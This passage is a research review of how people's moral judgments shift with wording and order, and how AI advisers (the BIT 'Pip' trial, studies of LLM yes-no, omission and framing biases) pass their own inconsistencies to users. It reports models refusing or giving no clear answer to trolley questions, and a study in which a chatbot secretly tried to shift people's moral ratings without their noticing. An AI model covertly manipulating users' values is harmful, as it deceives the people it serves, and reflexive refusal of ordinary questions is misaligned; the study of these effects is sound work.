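Following only the pairs of ratings that were inconsistent at first exaggerates the improvement, because extreme results tend to be closer to the average when measured again. Suppose someone rates two versions of a case 2 and 5 because she misread one of them. When she answers again, she will probably read it properly, and the gap will shrink even if she never thinks about consistency. Someone else may give both versions the same rating by luck and different ratings the second time, but a researcher who follows only the inconsistent pairs will miss that change.

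This drift could be large enough to explain the 38%. In the group that used separate screens, 39% of pairs were consistent in the first round. If people had forgotten their first answers and answered afresh, with the same tendency to be inconsistent, about 39% of the inconsistent pairs would have become consistent by chance. An equal number of consistent pairs would have become inconsistent, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Real people don't answer entirely afresh, so chance probably accounts for less of the 38%, but we can't tell from that figure how much less.

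The average score over everyone avoids this problem, because it includes the pairs that started out consistent and could only get worse. It fell even among people who again saw the cases on separate screens, so judging them twice did help. Comparing the randomised groups is better still, because drift and practice should affect them about equally. The score fell by 2.12 points in the group that saw the pairs together and by 1.43 in the group that saw them separately. Side-by-side comparison therefore accounted for about 0.7 points, or a third of the improvement, and the rest would have happened without it.

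The experiment was short and online, and both rounds took place within it, so it doesn't show whether people would stand by their revised answers a week later. The abstract doesn't describe the five pairs, so readers can't judge from it whether they can safely be treated as equivalent.

### What side-by-side comparison does to cases that differ

In that experiment, the right response to each pair was to rate both cases the same, whatever the rating. People also often compare cases that may differ, and seeing them side by side can change their judgments too. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) studied Switch and Drop in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*. Most people approve of Switch and disapprove of Drop when they see each case alone, which fits the doctrine of double effect.

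People who considered the two cases together tended to abandon that distinction. Some decided that acting was right in both cases because it saves more lives, while others decided that it was wrong in both because it kills someone. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that comparing cases could polarise moral judgment.

If people split evenly between the two principles, the average rating could stay about the same while everyone became more consistent. Two people who began with the same mixed verdicts could also end up disagreeing about both cases, which a consistency score would not show.

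This is roughly the opposite of what reflection did in 2015, when people who thought longer were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same. People may find more to say against Push or Drop when they think about one case at a time, but may look for a single rule that covers both when they see them together. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe research on ordinary choices with similar results. When people see one job offer at a time, they rate a $75,000 offer with the same pay for similar candidates above an $85,000 offer when similar candidates get $95,000. When they see both offers, they prefer the $85,000 one. The usual explanation is that comparison pushes people toward principles they can easily state and defend.

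That may be why the doctrine of double effect does badly in a direct comparison. In an earlier study that Barak-Corren and colleagues cite, a large majority of the people who approved of Switch and disapproved of Push couldn't justify the difference. Someone who can't say why two cases differ may conclude that they don't. She could be right, but philosophers have defended the distinction for decades, and it would be odd to count her as a better judge only because she couldn't put her reason into words. Similarly, an aid that shows users a case that only looks similar could lead them to give up a distinction they have good reason to make.

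### Moral consistency reasoning

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a process they call moral consistency reasoning, which would explain why seeing the matching case helps. It begins when a person has judged two cases differently although they are, in Campbell and Kumar's words, "by one's own lights, similar in morally relevant respects". People dislike treating like cases differently, so once she notices the conflict, she must either revise the verdict that seems less defensible or accept the inconsistency and give up the claim to have a good reason for either verdict. Campbell and Kumar distinguish this from applying a general principle, since she only needs to compare two cases. They think it has driven much of the moral progress of recent centuries, such as the abolition of slavery.

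On this theory, general advice to reflect may fail because it leaves people to find the second case for themselves, while a side-by-side display provides it. *Fallible but improvable* reports results that fit this theory reasonably well, as the paper itself notes. People who openly recognised that they had been inconsistent were more likely to fix it. But some people became more consistent without acknowledging a conflict, and others acknowledged one and left it unresolved. The first group is hard for the theory to explain, because it says that people revise their verdicts when they notice a conflict. Some of them may have noticed one without admitting it, or their ratings may simply have drifted together.

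Campbell and Kumar's own evidence is weaker. They rely on order effects, including those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, and argue that people who have condemned Push see no relevant difference in Switch and so condemn it too. Rehren and Blunden object that none of the three papers Campbell and Kumar cite set out to test consistency reasoning, and that other researchers have explained the same results as learning or as a shift of attention. Order effects can't support one of these explanations over the others unless an experiment separates them.

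Rehren and Blunden also argue that the effects are too small to explain how whole societies changed their minds about slavery or gay marriage. In the 2012 study, seeing Push first moved the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale. The shift was a full point in 2015, which makes their argument less persuasive for Switch, but their more general point holds. Small changes might add up if people reasoned this way often and the changes lasted, but they found no data on either. They claim only that nobody has shown that consistency reasoning changes many minds, not that it doesn't happen.

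If Campbell and Kumar are right about order effects, people judge Switch more harshly after Push because they want to be consistent. An aid that urged users to treat similar cases alike could then make the order effect larger. Letting users revise their first verdict might avoid this, because they could soften their judgment of Push instead of judging Switch more harshly. In the 2026 experiment, people could change either answer in the second round.

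### Asking someone else

The consistency question in the third group relied on people to spot their own mistakes, which they aren't very good at. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, ran two experiments with samples of 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. In both, people recognised inconsistency in others' judgments more often than in their own.

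The researchers tested three explanations. If people were making excuses for themselves, having to account for their judgments to others should have reduced the difference, but it had no effect. People did spend longer checking other people's answers than their own, but this explained only a small part of the difference. The experiment found no support for the third explanation, that people understand other people's reasons less well and so miss what might justify the apparent conflict. The effect replicated, but nobody yet knows what causes it.

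Voorhoeve and his colleagues think the practical lesson is to ask others to scrutinise our moral views, according to a notice from the London School of Economics, *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025). Asking a friend to read both of your answers is therefore another method that needs no AI, and a natural alternative to a chatbot that does the same. But the friend has to do more than recognise a conflict between your answers, and the experiments didn't test whether pointing it out would change your mind.

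After their reflection condition failed, Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested other methods. One was to change how people encounter a choice, and showing paired cases together is an example. Another was training with feedback and social support. Feedback is hard to give when nobody knows the right answers, but a trainer could tell people how often they contradicted themselves. No published trial seems to have tested whether this kind of feedback, or discussion with another person, reduces moral framing effects.

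### What an AI aid has to beat

The side-by-side display is the standard for an aid to beat. Suppose people used an aid in the second round of an experiment like the one in *Fallible but improvable*, and their average score fell from 5.1 to 3.0. That reduction of about 40% would only match what people achieved without AI when they saw the pairs on one screen.

Showing that an AI aid beats side-by-side comparison takes more participants than showing that it beats no help. If the aid improved on the side-by-side display by half as much as that display improved on separate screens, the trial would need about 860 people in each group.

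An AI aid that only did as well as the side-by-side display could still be useful, because it could write the second case. In an experiment, the researchers supply both versions, but someone deciding whether to report a colleague has only one version of her situation. A researcher could test the aid's ability to write cases by giving one group pairs written by experts and having the aid write the second case for another group. Equal scores would count in the aid's favour if independent readers agreed that its cases were equivalent to the originals.

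## What happened when people judged dilemmas with a language model at hand

No published trial appears to have measured whether an AI aid makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to wording or order, or to have compared such an aid with a side-by-side display. The closest is an online experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioural research consultancy, ran in August 2025. Its report, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), gives results for 3,793 adults in the UK and the US who answered four questions designed to provoke well-known biases and judged two trolley cases. Most of them could consult a chatbot.

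### Four ways of offering the chatbot

BIT built the chatbot, called Pip, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pip's instructions included the text of whichever question was on the participant's screen. A computer assigned each person to one of four groups:

- No AI. These people answered the questions unaided.
- AI on request. A chat with Pip was available below each question, but people could answer without opening it.
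- AI advice shown. People had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer.
- Reflective AI. People had to send a message here too, but Pip's instructions were to withhold answers and ask questions, such as "What would a successful outcome look like?"

BIT gives two accounts of how the group shown advice received it. Its summary says that Pip's advice appeared by default. Its description of the method and its companion report, *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), both say that people had to send a message first. The companion report adds that the message box already contained a request for help. The more detailed version is probably right, so one click was enough to produce the advice, and nothing made people read it.

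Participants took longer when they chatted with the AI. The median time was about six minutes without AI, just over seven with AI on request, and just under ten in the other two groups (9 minutes 49 seconds and 9 minutes 48 seconds). Since those two groups took almost the same time, extra time alone can't explain any difference between them.

### The trolley cases

In BIT's version of Switch, Denise is on a train whose driver has fainted, and she can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. In its version of Push, Frank can shove a large man off a bridge to stop a train. Participants said whether each act was morally okay and guessed what percentage of other people would say so. Half saw Switch first, and the rest saw Push first.

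The approval rates below come from adding up the coefficients in BIT's regression table, which adjusts for characteristics such as age, income and education.

| | Approve of Switch | Approve of Push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 85% | 14% | 71 points |
| AI on request | 85% | 19% | 66 points |
| AI advice shown | 88% | 21% | 67 points |
| Reflective AI | 83% | 27% | 56 points |

Only the reflective AI narrowed the gap significantly, by 14 points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 21). The other two versions may have narrowed it slightly, but the trial could not reliably detect a reduction of four or five points.

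BIT suggests that the reflective AI made people consider the similarities between the two cases, "leading to more consistent decision making". According to its slide, the result concerns people who saw Switch and then Push, and so could compare the two. But the regression table doesn't fit that description. It has one row per person and tests whether Push came first. People who saw Push first were 71 points less likely to approve, a difference far too large to be an order effect on either case. The table makes sense if it records each person's verdict on whichever case she saw first. It would then compare two groups, neither of which had yet seen the other case in the experiment.

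If so, BIT's explanation can't be right, unless Pip brought up the other case unprompted or people remembered it from elsewhere. Pip's instructions for each case contained only that case. A simpler explanation is that the reflective AI made people more willing to approve of Push. That accounts for almost all of the change, since approval of Switch barely moved.

Confusion doesn't explain the change well. If the conversation had made some people answer at random, both approval rates would have moved toward 50%, and approval of Switch would have fallen about 12 points as approval of Push rose 13. Approval of Switch fell by less than two points.

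Pip's questions may have favoured one side. Someone asked what a successful outcome would look like is likely to think of the five survivors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told academics to weigh both sides, and they became slightly harsher about Push. Both tasks are called reflection, but people evidently reach different verdicts depending on what they are asked to reflect on. BIT didn't vary the questions, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

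Advice that Pip was free to give had less effect, which is surprising because ChatGPT's advice moved people's verdicts on Push in a 2023 experiment. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* notes that ChatGPT later stopped advising for or against sacrificing one person to save five. If Gemini was similarly reluctant, the people shown advice may have had little to follow.

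### Why this is not a smaller order effect

The 71-point gap is between verdicts on two different cases. BIT notes that pushing the man treats him as a means, which matters in Kantian ethics. The smaller gap could therefore as easily mean that people became worse at telling the cases apart as that their judgment improved.

The order effect on Switch in each group is approval among people who judged Switch first minus approval among people who had already judged Push. The regression table leaves out second verdicts, so it gives only the first of these two numbers. The order effect therefore can't be calculated from the table for any group, with or without AI.

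If the slide's description is right and the table's is wrong, the result could even mean that order mattered more. The reflective AI might have made people approve of Push more often only when they had just approved of Switch. The gap between the two cases would then shrink for people who saw Switch first, but verdicts on Push would depend more on what came before it.

BIT collected both verdicts in both orders, so it could reanalyse its data to settle this. After exclusions, it had about 580 people per order without AI and 375 with the reflective AI. If the unaided order effect was as large as the 16 points that Lanteri and colleagues found for Switch, the trial had a little under an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by half with the AI, which is enough to make the reanalysis worthwhile.

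### Biases with a better answer

The other four questions concerned biases for which some answers are better than others. Each question had two versions, and the bias was the gap between the answers to the two versions.

In the sunk-cost question, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the library had a better room for free. Money they couldn't get back should not affect the choice, but they were more likely to keep the hotel if they had paid $300 rather than $30. In the outcome-bias question, a taxi driver had taken the route on which drivers are late less often. People were more likely to switch to the worse route if they read that the passenger had missed the flight than if they read that the trip had gone smoothly.

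The decoy question offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that combined print and online access. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription that cost as much as the combined one, so there was little reason to choose it. Adding it should not change the choice between the other two, but it made people less likely to choose the cheap one.

| Gap between the two versions, in points | No AI | AI on request | AI advice shown | Reflective AI |
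|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The advice shown to people reduced the sunk-cost gap by almost half and the outcome-bias gap by about two thirds, but tripled the decoy gap. All three changes were statistically significant. AI on request also significantly increased the decoy gap. The reflective AI did not significantly change any of the three gaps.

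For the fourth question, people judged whether the number of babies born in the US each day was more or less than a random figure, then estimated the number. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher when the figure was 50,000 than when it was 100. In the group shown advice, the difference was at most 2,000, because Pip could supply the true number, about 9,900. With the reflective AI, which withheld that number, the difference was about 20,000.

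An AI that answers questions can therefore remove a bias by replacing the user's judgment with a better one, as long as its own answer is good. In BIT's tests of Pip, the answers about the magazine subscription were not good. Pip's replies could correctly identify the print-only subscription as a decoy that pushes people toward the expensive option, then recommend the expensive option based on the same comparison. When the decoy was absent, the replies could mistake the expensive subscription for a pricing trick and steer people toward the cheap one. So the decoy changed Pip's advice, which changed what people chose.

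BIT didn't reproduce the usual decoy effect, in which the added option makes the expensive subscription more popular. Without AI, the decoy drew some people away from the cheap subscription but didn't increase the share choosing the expensive one. The larger decoy gap with AI therefore reflects a greater shift away from the cheap subscription, not a tripling of an established bias.

The reflective AI produced little measurable improvement on the questions that had a better answer. It clearly narrowed only one gap, between Switch and Push, and no one can say whether that was an improvement.

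### The people who gave up

Many people who had to talk to Pip abandoned the experiment. These are the numbers in BIT's appendix:

| | Started | Finished | Share finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,301 | 1,225 | 94% |
| AI on request | 1,285 | 1,072 | 83% |
| AI advice shown | 1,301 | 908 | 70% |
| Reflective AI | 1,221 | 791 | 65% |

People who finished tended to be younger and better off than those who didn't, and were less often employed. Among those in the final analysis, 42% of the group without AI had used a language model before, compared with 50% of the group with the reflective AI. BIT judged the groups acceptably similar on the characteristics it had measured, but warned that they might differ on others.

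The same appendix contains a small error. BIT excluded the fastest 5% of each group from its main analysis for rushing, but it lists 1,081 people in the AI-on-request group after this exclusion, nine more than the 1,072 who finished. The figure should almost certainly be 1,018, which is 95% of 1,072 and makes the four groups add up to 3,793.

A rough calculation shows how much the dropout could matter for the trolley result. For every 100 people who would have finished without AI, about 31 gave up when they had to use the reflective AI. The calculation assumes that the AI changed nobody's mind, that everyone who finished with it would also have finished without it, and that nobody approves of Push while rejecting Switch. On these assumptions, 71 of the 100 approve of Switch and reject Push. If people gave up at random, about 22 of the 31 would come from these 71, and the gap would stay at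 about 71 points. If all 31 came from the 71, only 40 of the remaining 69 people would approve of Switch and reject Push, a gap of 58 points, which is close to the 56 that BIT observed.

It seems unlikely that they all thought that way. But if 26 of the 31 did, instead of the 22 we would expect by chance, the gap would fall to about 65 points, and that drop would account for nearly half of the observed reduction.

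Conversations with the AI probably caused at least some of the rise in approval of Push from 14% to 27%. Even if everyone who approved had stayed, dropout alone could have raised approval only to about 20%. The gap between 20% and 27% is only about twice the sampling error, though.

BIT ran a more formal check of the same kind, using a method Lee published in 2009. The method removes the most extreme answers from the groups that lost fewer people, as if the people who left the other groups had held similar answers, and checks whether the result holds. Under these worst-case assumptions, some of the trolley, sunk-cost, outcome-bias and decoy results could shrink a lot or reverse. The worst case is rarely the true one, but the range of possible results is wide because a third of a group dropped out.

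Dropout is a problem for any trial that makes people consult an aid. Making the aid optional keeps more people in the trial, but many then never use it, so the trial measures the effect of offering the aid rather than of using it. Paying people more to finish would help, as would giving the unaided group an equally tedious task.

### Other experiments with AI-assisted people

Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, had 434 people make decisions affected by cognitive biases, consult ChatGPT once, and decide again. Some used ChatGPT with standard instructions and others with instructions meant to induce reflection. The standard version significantly reduced the influence of the biases in every scenario. The reflective version did not improve on it, although the researchers had expected it to.

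This agrees with BIT's results in one respect, since asking for reflection added nothing to ordinary advice on everyday decisions. ChatGPT's contribution to the improvement is harder to judge, because people in *Fallible but improvable* improved just by answering twice.

How an experiment presents the AI also affects its results. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares people who read a screenshot of AI advice with people who talk to a live chatbot. It finds that the two groups behave meaningfully differently, and that screenshots can exaggerate the effect. In its second study, hidden instructions telling the chatbot to counteract decision biases changed people's choices by a large amount. The results depended heavily on how people used the chatbot, which varied widely. A trial of a moral reasoning aid should therefore use live conversations and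 keep the transcripts, because an average effect near zero could hide some users who reconsidered their verdicts and others who typed only one word.

Talking to a chatbot doesn't reduce framing effects by itself. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 1,648 people made classic choices through a chatbot that presented the options but didn't help them choose. Three of the six problems tested framing, including a choice between risky and certain options like the one in the disease problem, and the framing effect still appeared. The experiment is a useful baseline for trials of an aid, because any reduction would have to come from what the chatbot says.

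### What lasts after the AI has gone

At the end of its experiment, BIT took Pip away and asked everyone two new questions. In one, people chose between gym memberships, with or without a decoy. In the other, they said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, and some read that they had already bought a ticket they couldn't return. The sunk-cost and decoy effects did not differ significantly in size between the groups.

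The people who had seen good advice about the hotel room showed no clear sign of applying it to the cinema ticket a few minutes later, or of having picked up the larger decoy effect. A small carry-over could have gone undetected, particularly because the cinema question offered only four answers, from "not at all" to "very much", and the groups had lost different people by then. BIT didn't test whether the reflective AI's effect on the trolley cases carried over to a new dilemma.

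There is better evidence that AI can have a lasting effect on which verdict people favour than on how consistent they are. BIT cites research in which clinicians who had used a biased model for diagnosis kept making biased judgments after they lost access to it. Two experiments published in 2026 found lasting shifts in moral judgment.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the same people discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o and then judged it again. One version argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from the greatest overall benefit (utilitarianism). Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas once more without AI.

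The researchers scored the answers with a method that estimates a person's attachment to moral rules separately from their concern for overall benefit. Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and did not change the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for overall benefit. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained.

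Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Some people may instead have remembered their earlier verdicts and repeated them, since the dilemmas were the same, though the researchers considered two weeks long enough to limit this. In a second experiment, the shifts also influenced how people evaluated social and political policies, which memory of the dilemmas can't easily explain.

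The second study was smaller, and its chatbot was more manipulative. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

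Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though these came from only 26 people. Ratings of acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed about the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

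The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because the average rating of the acts in them was already near the middle (5.6). Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such drift, but a control group with equally extreme ratings would have been more convincing.

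Neither experiment measured whether people became less sensitive to wording or order. A lasting shift in their judgments could still affect a test of consistency. If a chatbot persuades someone to care mainly about the number of deaths, she will tend to approve of both Switch and Push, whichever she sees first. Her order effect may shrink and stay small for weeks, because she now follows a rule that gives both cases the same answer.

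## How the AI's own sensitivity to wording reaches its user

An AI adviser can pass on its own sensitivity to irrelevant changes, as the Behavioural Insights Team's chatbot did with the decoy subscription. The same could happen with a moral question if the AI's answer depends partly on how the user words the case and she gives that answer some weight in her own verdict. Researchers have measured how far models' moral answers shift with wording and how far people follow moral advice, but no published study appears to have measured how far wording shifts a user's verdict through the AI's answer.

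### Averaging in the advice

A simple formula gives a rough prediction from three quantities. The human gap is the difference in people's approval of an act between two wordings when they judge alone. The AI gap is the difference between the same two wordings in how often the AI recommends the act. The weight w runs from 0, for users who ignore the AI, to 1, for users who always follow it.

aided gap = (1 − w) × human gap + w × AI gap

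Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under the other, a human gap of 20 points, and w is 0.4. If the AI gap is 5 points, the aided gap is 12 + 2 = 14. If the AI gap is 40 points, the aided gap is 12 + 16 = 28. The aid shrinks the framing effect if the AI is steadier than people and enlarges it if the AI is less steady. This table gives the aided gap for a human gap of 20 points:

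| AI gap | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| −30 | 10 | 0 | −20 |

In the last row, the AI's answers shift in the opposite direction from people's. At a weight of 0.4 the two biases cancel, so the users look perfectly consistent, although neither they nor the AI would be consistent alone. An AI that gives everyone the same answer also has a gap of zero, no matter how bad the answer is.

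The formula holds if a fixed share w of users adopt the AI's verdict and the rest ignore it, or if every user moves the fraction w of the way from her own rating to the AI's. It fails if users follow some recommendations more than others. Suppose the AI recommends the act to 70% of users under the first wording and 30% under the second, and that nobody follows advice to approve, but 40% of would-be approvers who are advised against the act follow that advice. Approval then falls from 60% to about 53% under the first wording and from 40% to about 29% under the second. The gap is 24 points instead of the 28 the formula gives, and the advice has also made people stricter on average. The formula also fails if the AI's explanation makes a user rethink the case, for example by mentioning deaths that her wording left out.

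The Behavioural Insights Team's results give a rough idea of how large w can be. If the advice that cut the outcome-bias gap from 32 points to 10 was the same for both versions of the question, w must have been about 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the sunk-cost question. The rise in the decoy gap from 10 points to 30 requires a weight of at least 0.22, even if the decoy reversed every recommendation. The experiment's dropout problem affects these figures too, and people may weigh advice about a hotel room differently from advice about a life. Still, the figures suggest 0.4 is a reasonable value for an example.

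### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with people. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did (omission bias). They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded (yes-no bias). Suppose one user asks whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and another asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both gives them opposite advice about the same choice.

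According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 points between the "yes" and "no" versions of everyday dilemmas, while the models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. For people who give a model's answer a weight of 0.4 and their own a weight of 0.6, the model most sensitive to wording would raise the gap from 4.6 points to about 16 if both gaps run in the same direction, and to about 11 if they run in opposite directions. The least sensitive model would raise it to about 7 in the first case and lower it to about 1 in the second.

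In one respect, the models and people differed even more in omission bias. When a choice involved helping others, people took the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models' advice could then create a gap of about 20 points in users who had none. This is less clearly a mistake than changing an answer because the question was turned around, since many people think that doing something is morally different from letting it happen.

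Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found both biases again, the second with dilemmas adapted from an internet forum. Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version Meta had trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Companies shape chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, and a person who sees only one version of a question cannot notice that the other version would have produced the opposite answer.

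Cheung and colleagues measured only the advice, not its effect on users. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes Maier as saying that how far these biases sway people in practice is "still an open question".

### What produces the bias in newer models

Those four models are now old. Huang tested ten newer ones from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 moral dilemmas and collected 1.35 million answers. Huang wanted to find out what makes up a yes-no bias, because a "no" can reflect the model's verdict, a tendency to choose that word, or a tendency to choose whichever answer appears in that position.

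Huang separated these effects by asking the model both whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, printing "yes" before "no" half the time. A second experiment replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model still tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, whether approval or opposition, the word "yes" can't be the cause.

The largest biases came almost entirely from the wording and position of the answer options. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when "yes" was the answer that endorsed it than when "no" was. About 70 of those points came from a bias toward the word "no", and 21 from a bias toward the last option. The estimate rests on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for affirming or denying.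 Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly.

Some of the newest models have a different problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-no questions, with a gap of 8 points that could be chance. With neutral labels, it favored the answer that affirmed the question by 42 points, and Huang found the same bias with every other set of labels tested. Presumably a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" roughly cancel in an ordinary question. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same bias, at 26 or 32 points depending on its settings. A developer who checks a model only by reversing yes-no questions would therefore pass Luna, but its users could still get contradictory advice when they phrase their questions another way.

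Reasoning reduced these biases but did not remove them. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's gap by about 70 points, and Luna's bias toward affirming fell from 42 points to 22 as its reasoning setting rose. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind. But neither newer nor larger models were reliably less biased.

Most chatbot users read a few paragraphs rather than a one-word answer, which may spare them much of the AI's sensitivity to wording. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5% of the 23,035 replies chose one course of action. Those decisions agreed well with the models' graded ratings of the same options, with a typical correlation of 0.87. An aid that answers in prose should therefore avoid biases that come from the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*,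 found that format can matter a great deal, since even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers.

Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas, though, only the form of the question. A user of a moral reasoning aid writes both.

### How the user tells the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva studied how the way a conflict is told affects models' judgments of it. They collected 2,939 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged who was at fault, producing 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts.

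Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as changing the weather. Two changed the point of view, by turning the post into a third-person story or into a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon. The other six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". This table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Disagreement when the same post was judged three times |
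|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more than the models' ordinary randomness does, but their comparison understates the relative effect of the edits. The last column, which measures randomness, counts a post if any of three answers differed, while each rewritten post got only one answer and so had fewer chances to differ. Even so, surface edits changed nearly twice as many of GPT-4.1's verdicts as randomness did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than randomness, however the two are compared.

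It's harder to say how much of that effect is an error. Someone who tells her own story may leave out what makes her look bad, so a careful judge might treat a first-person account differently from a neutral report. That difference can't explain why 21.3% of verdicts changed when the story stayed in the first person and lost only its forum conventions. Part of the change may come from the instructions, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical.

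Persuasion cues, by contrast, matter because users supply them without being asked. Someone who already feels guilty might write that others have told her she was wrong, and cues of that kind raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 points. The AI would then strengthen the guilt that shaped her description. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised the share, by 1.9 points, which is the opposite of what a narrator would want. These cues also add a little evidence, so some of the change may be reasonable.

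The models were least stable on the posts that were hardest to judge. When a model first decided that nobody was at fault, 54% of its verdicts changed after a rewrite, compared with 9% when it had blamed the other person. People probably want advice most in the hard cases, where the wording has the most influence on the advice they get.

The rates in the table come from models instructed to pick a verdict, so they may not carry over to an ordinary chat. In one test on a sample of 1,200 posts, the models received only the post, with no such instruction, and tended to offer support and practical suggestions. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict. Another model sorted these replies into categories. Two human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the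 reply blamed the narrator at all.

The researchers also tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), which still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the instructions changed. All the models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones.

### When wording decides whether there is any advice

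A change in wording can also determine whether the AI gives advice at all. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley cases than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini, and varied the question.

The original question named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variation described the case in full. Another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for the equivalents of Switch and Push, from 100 requests each:

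| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible?" | Push, original | Push, described | Push, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In 69% of its replies on Switch, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer, so its 14% does not show a firm objection to sacrificing people. Once Himmelreich described the case, GPT-4o always said yes. The apparent difference between the two kinds of model on Switch therefore came mostly from the wording of one question. On Push, the reasoning models did give more utilitarian answers, though less consistently.

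"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, because an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on Push may not be a contradiction, then. But the same model answered yes to Switch in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may not have been following the question closely.

A refusal affects the user differently from a changed verdict because it gives her nothing to average with her own view. Suppose 80% of people approve of diverting the trolley under both wordings, so the wording makes no difference without the AI. If the AI refuses to answer under the first wording and always says yes under the second, and w is 0.4, approval stays at 80% under the first and rises to 88% under the second. The AI has created a framing effect of 8 points without giving contradictory verdicts.

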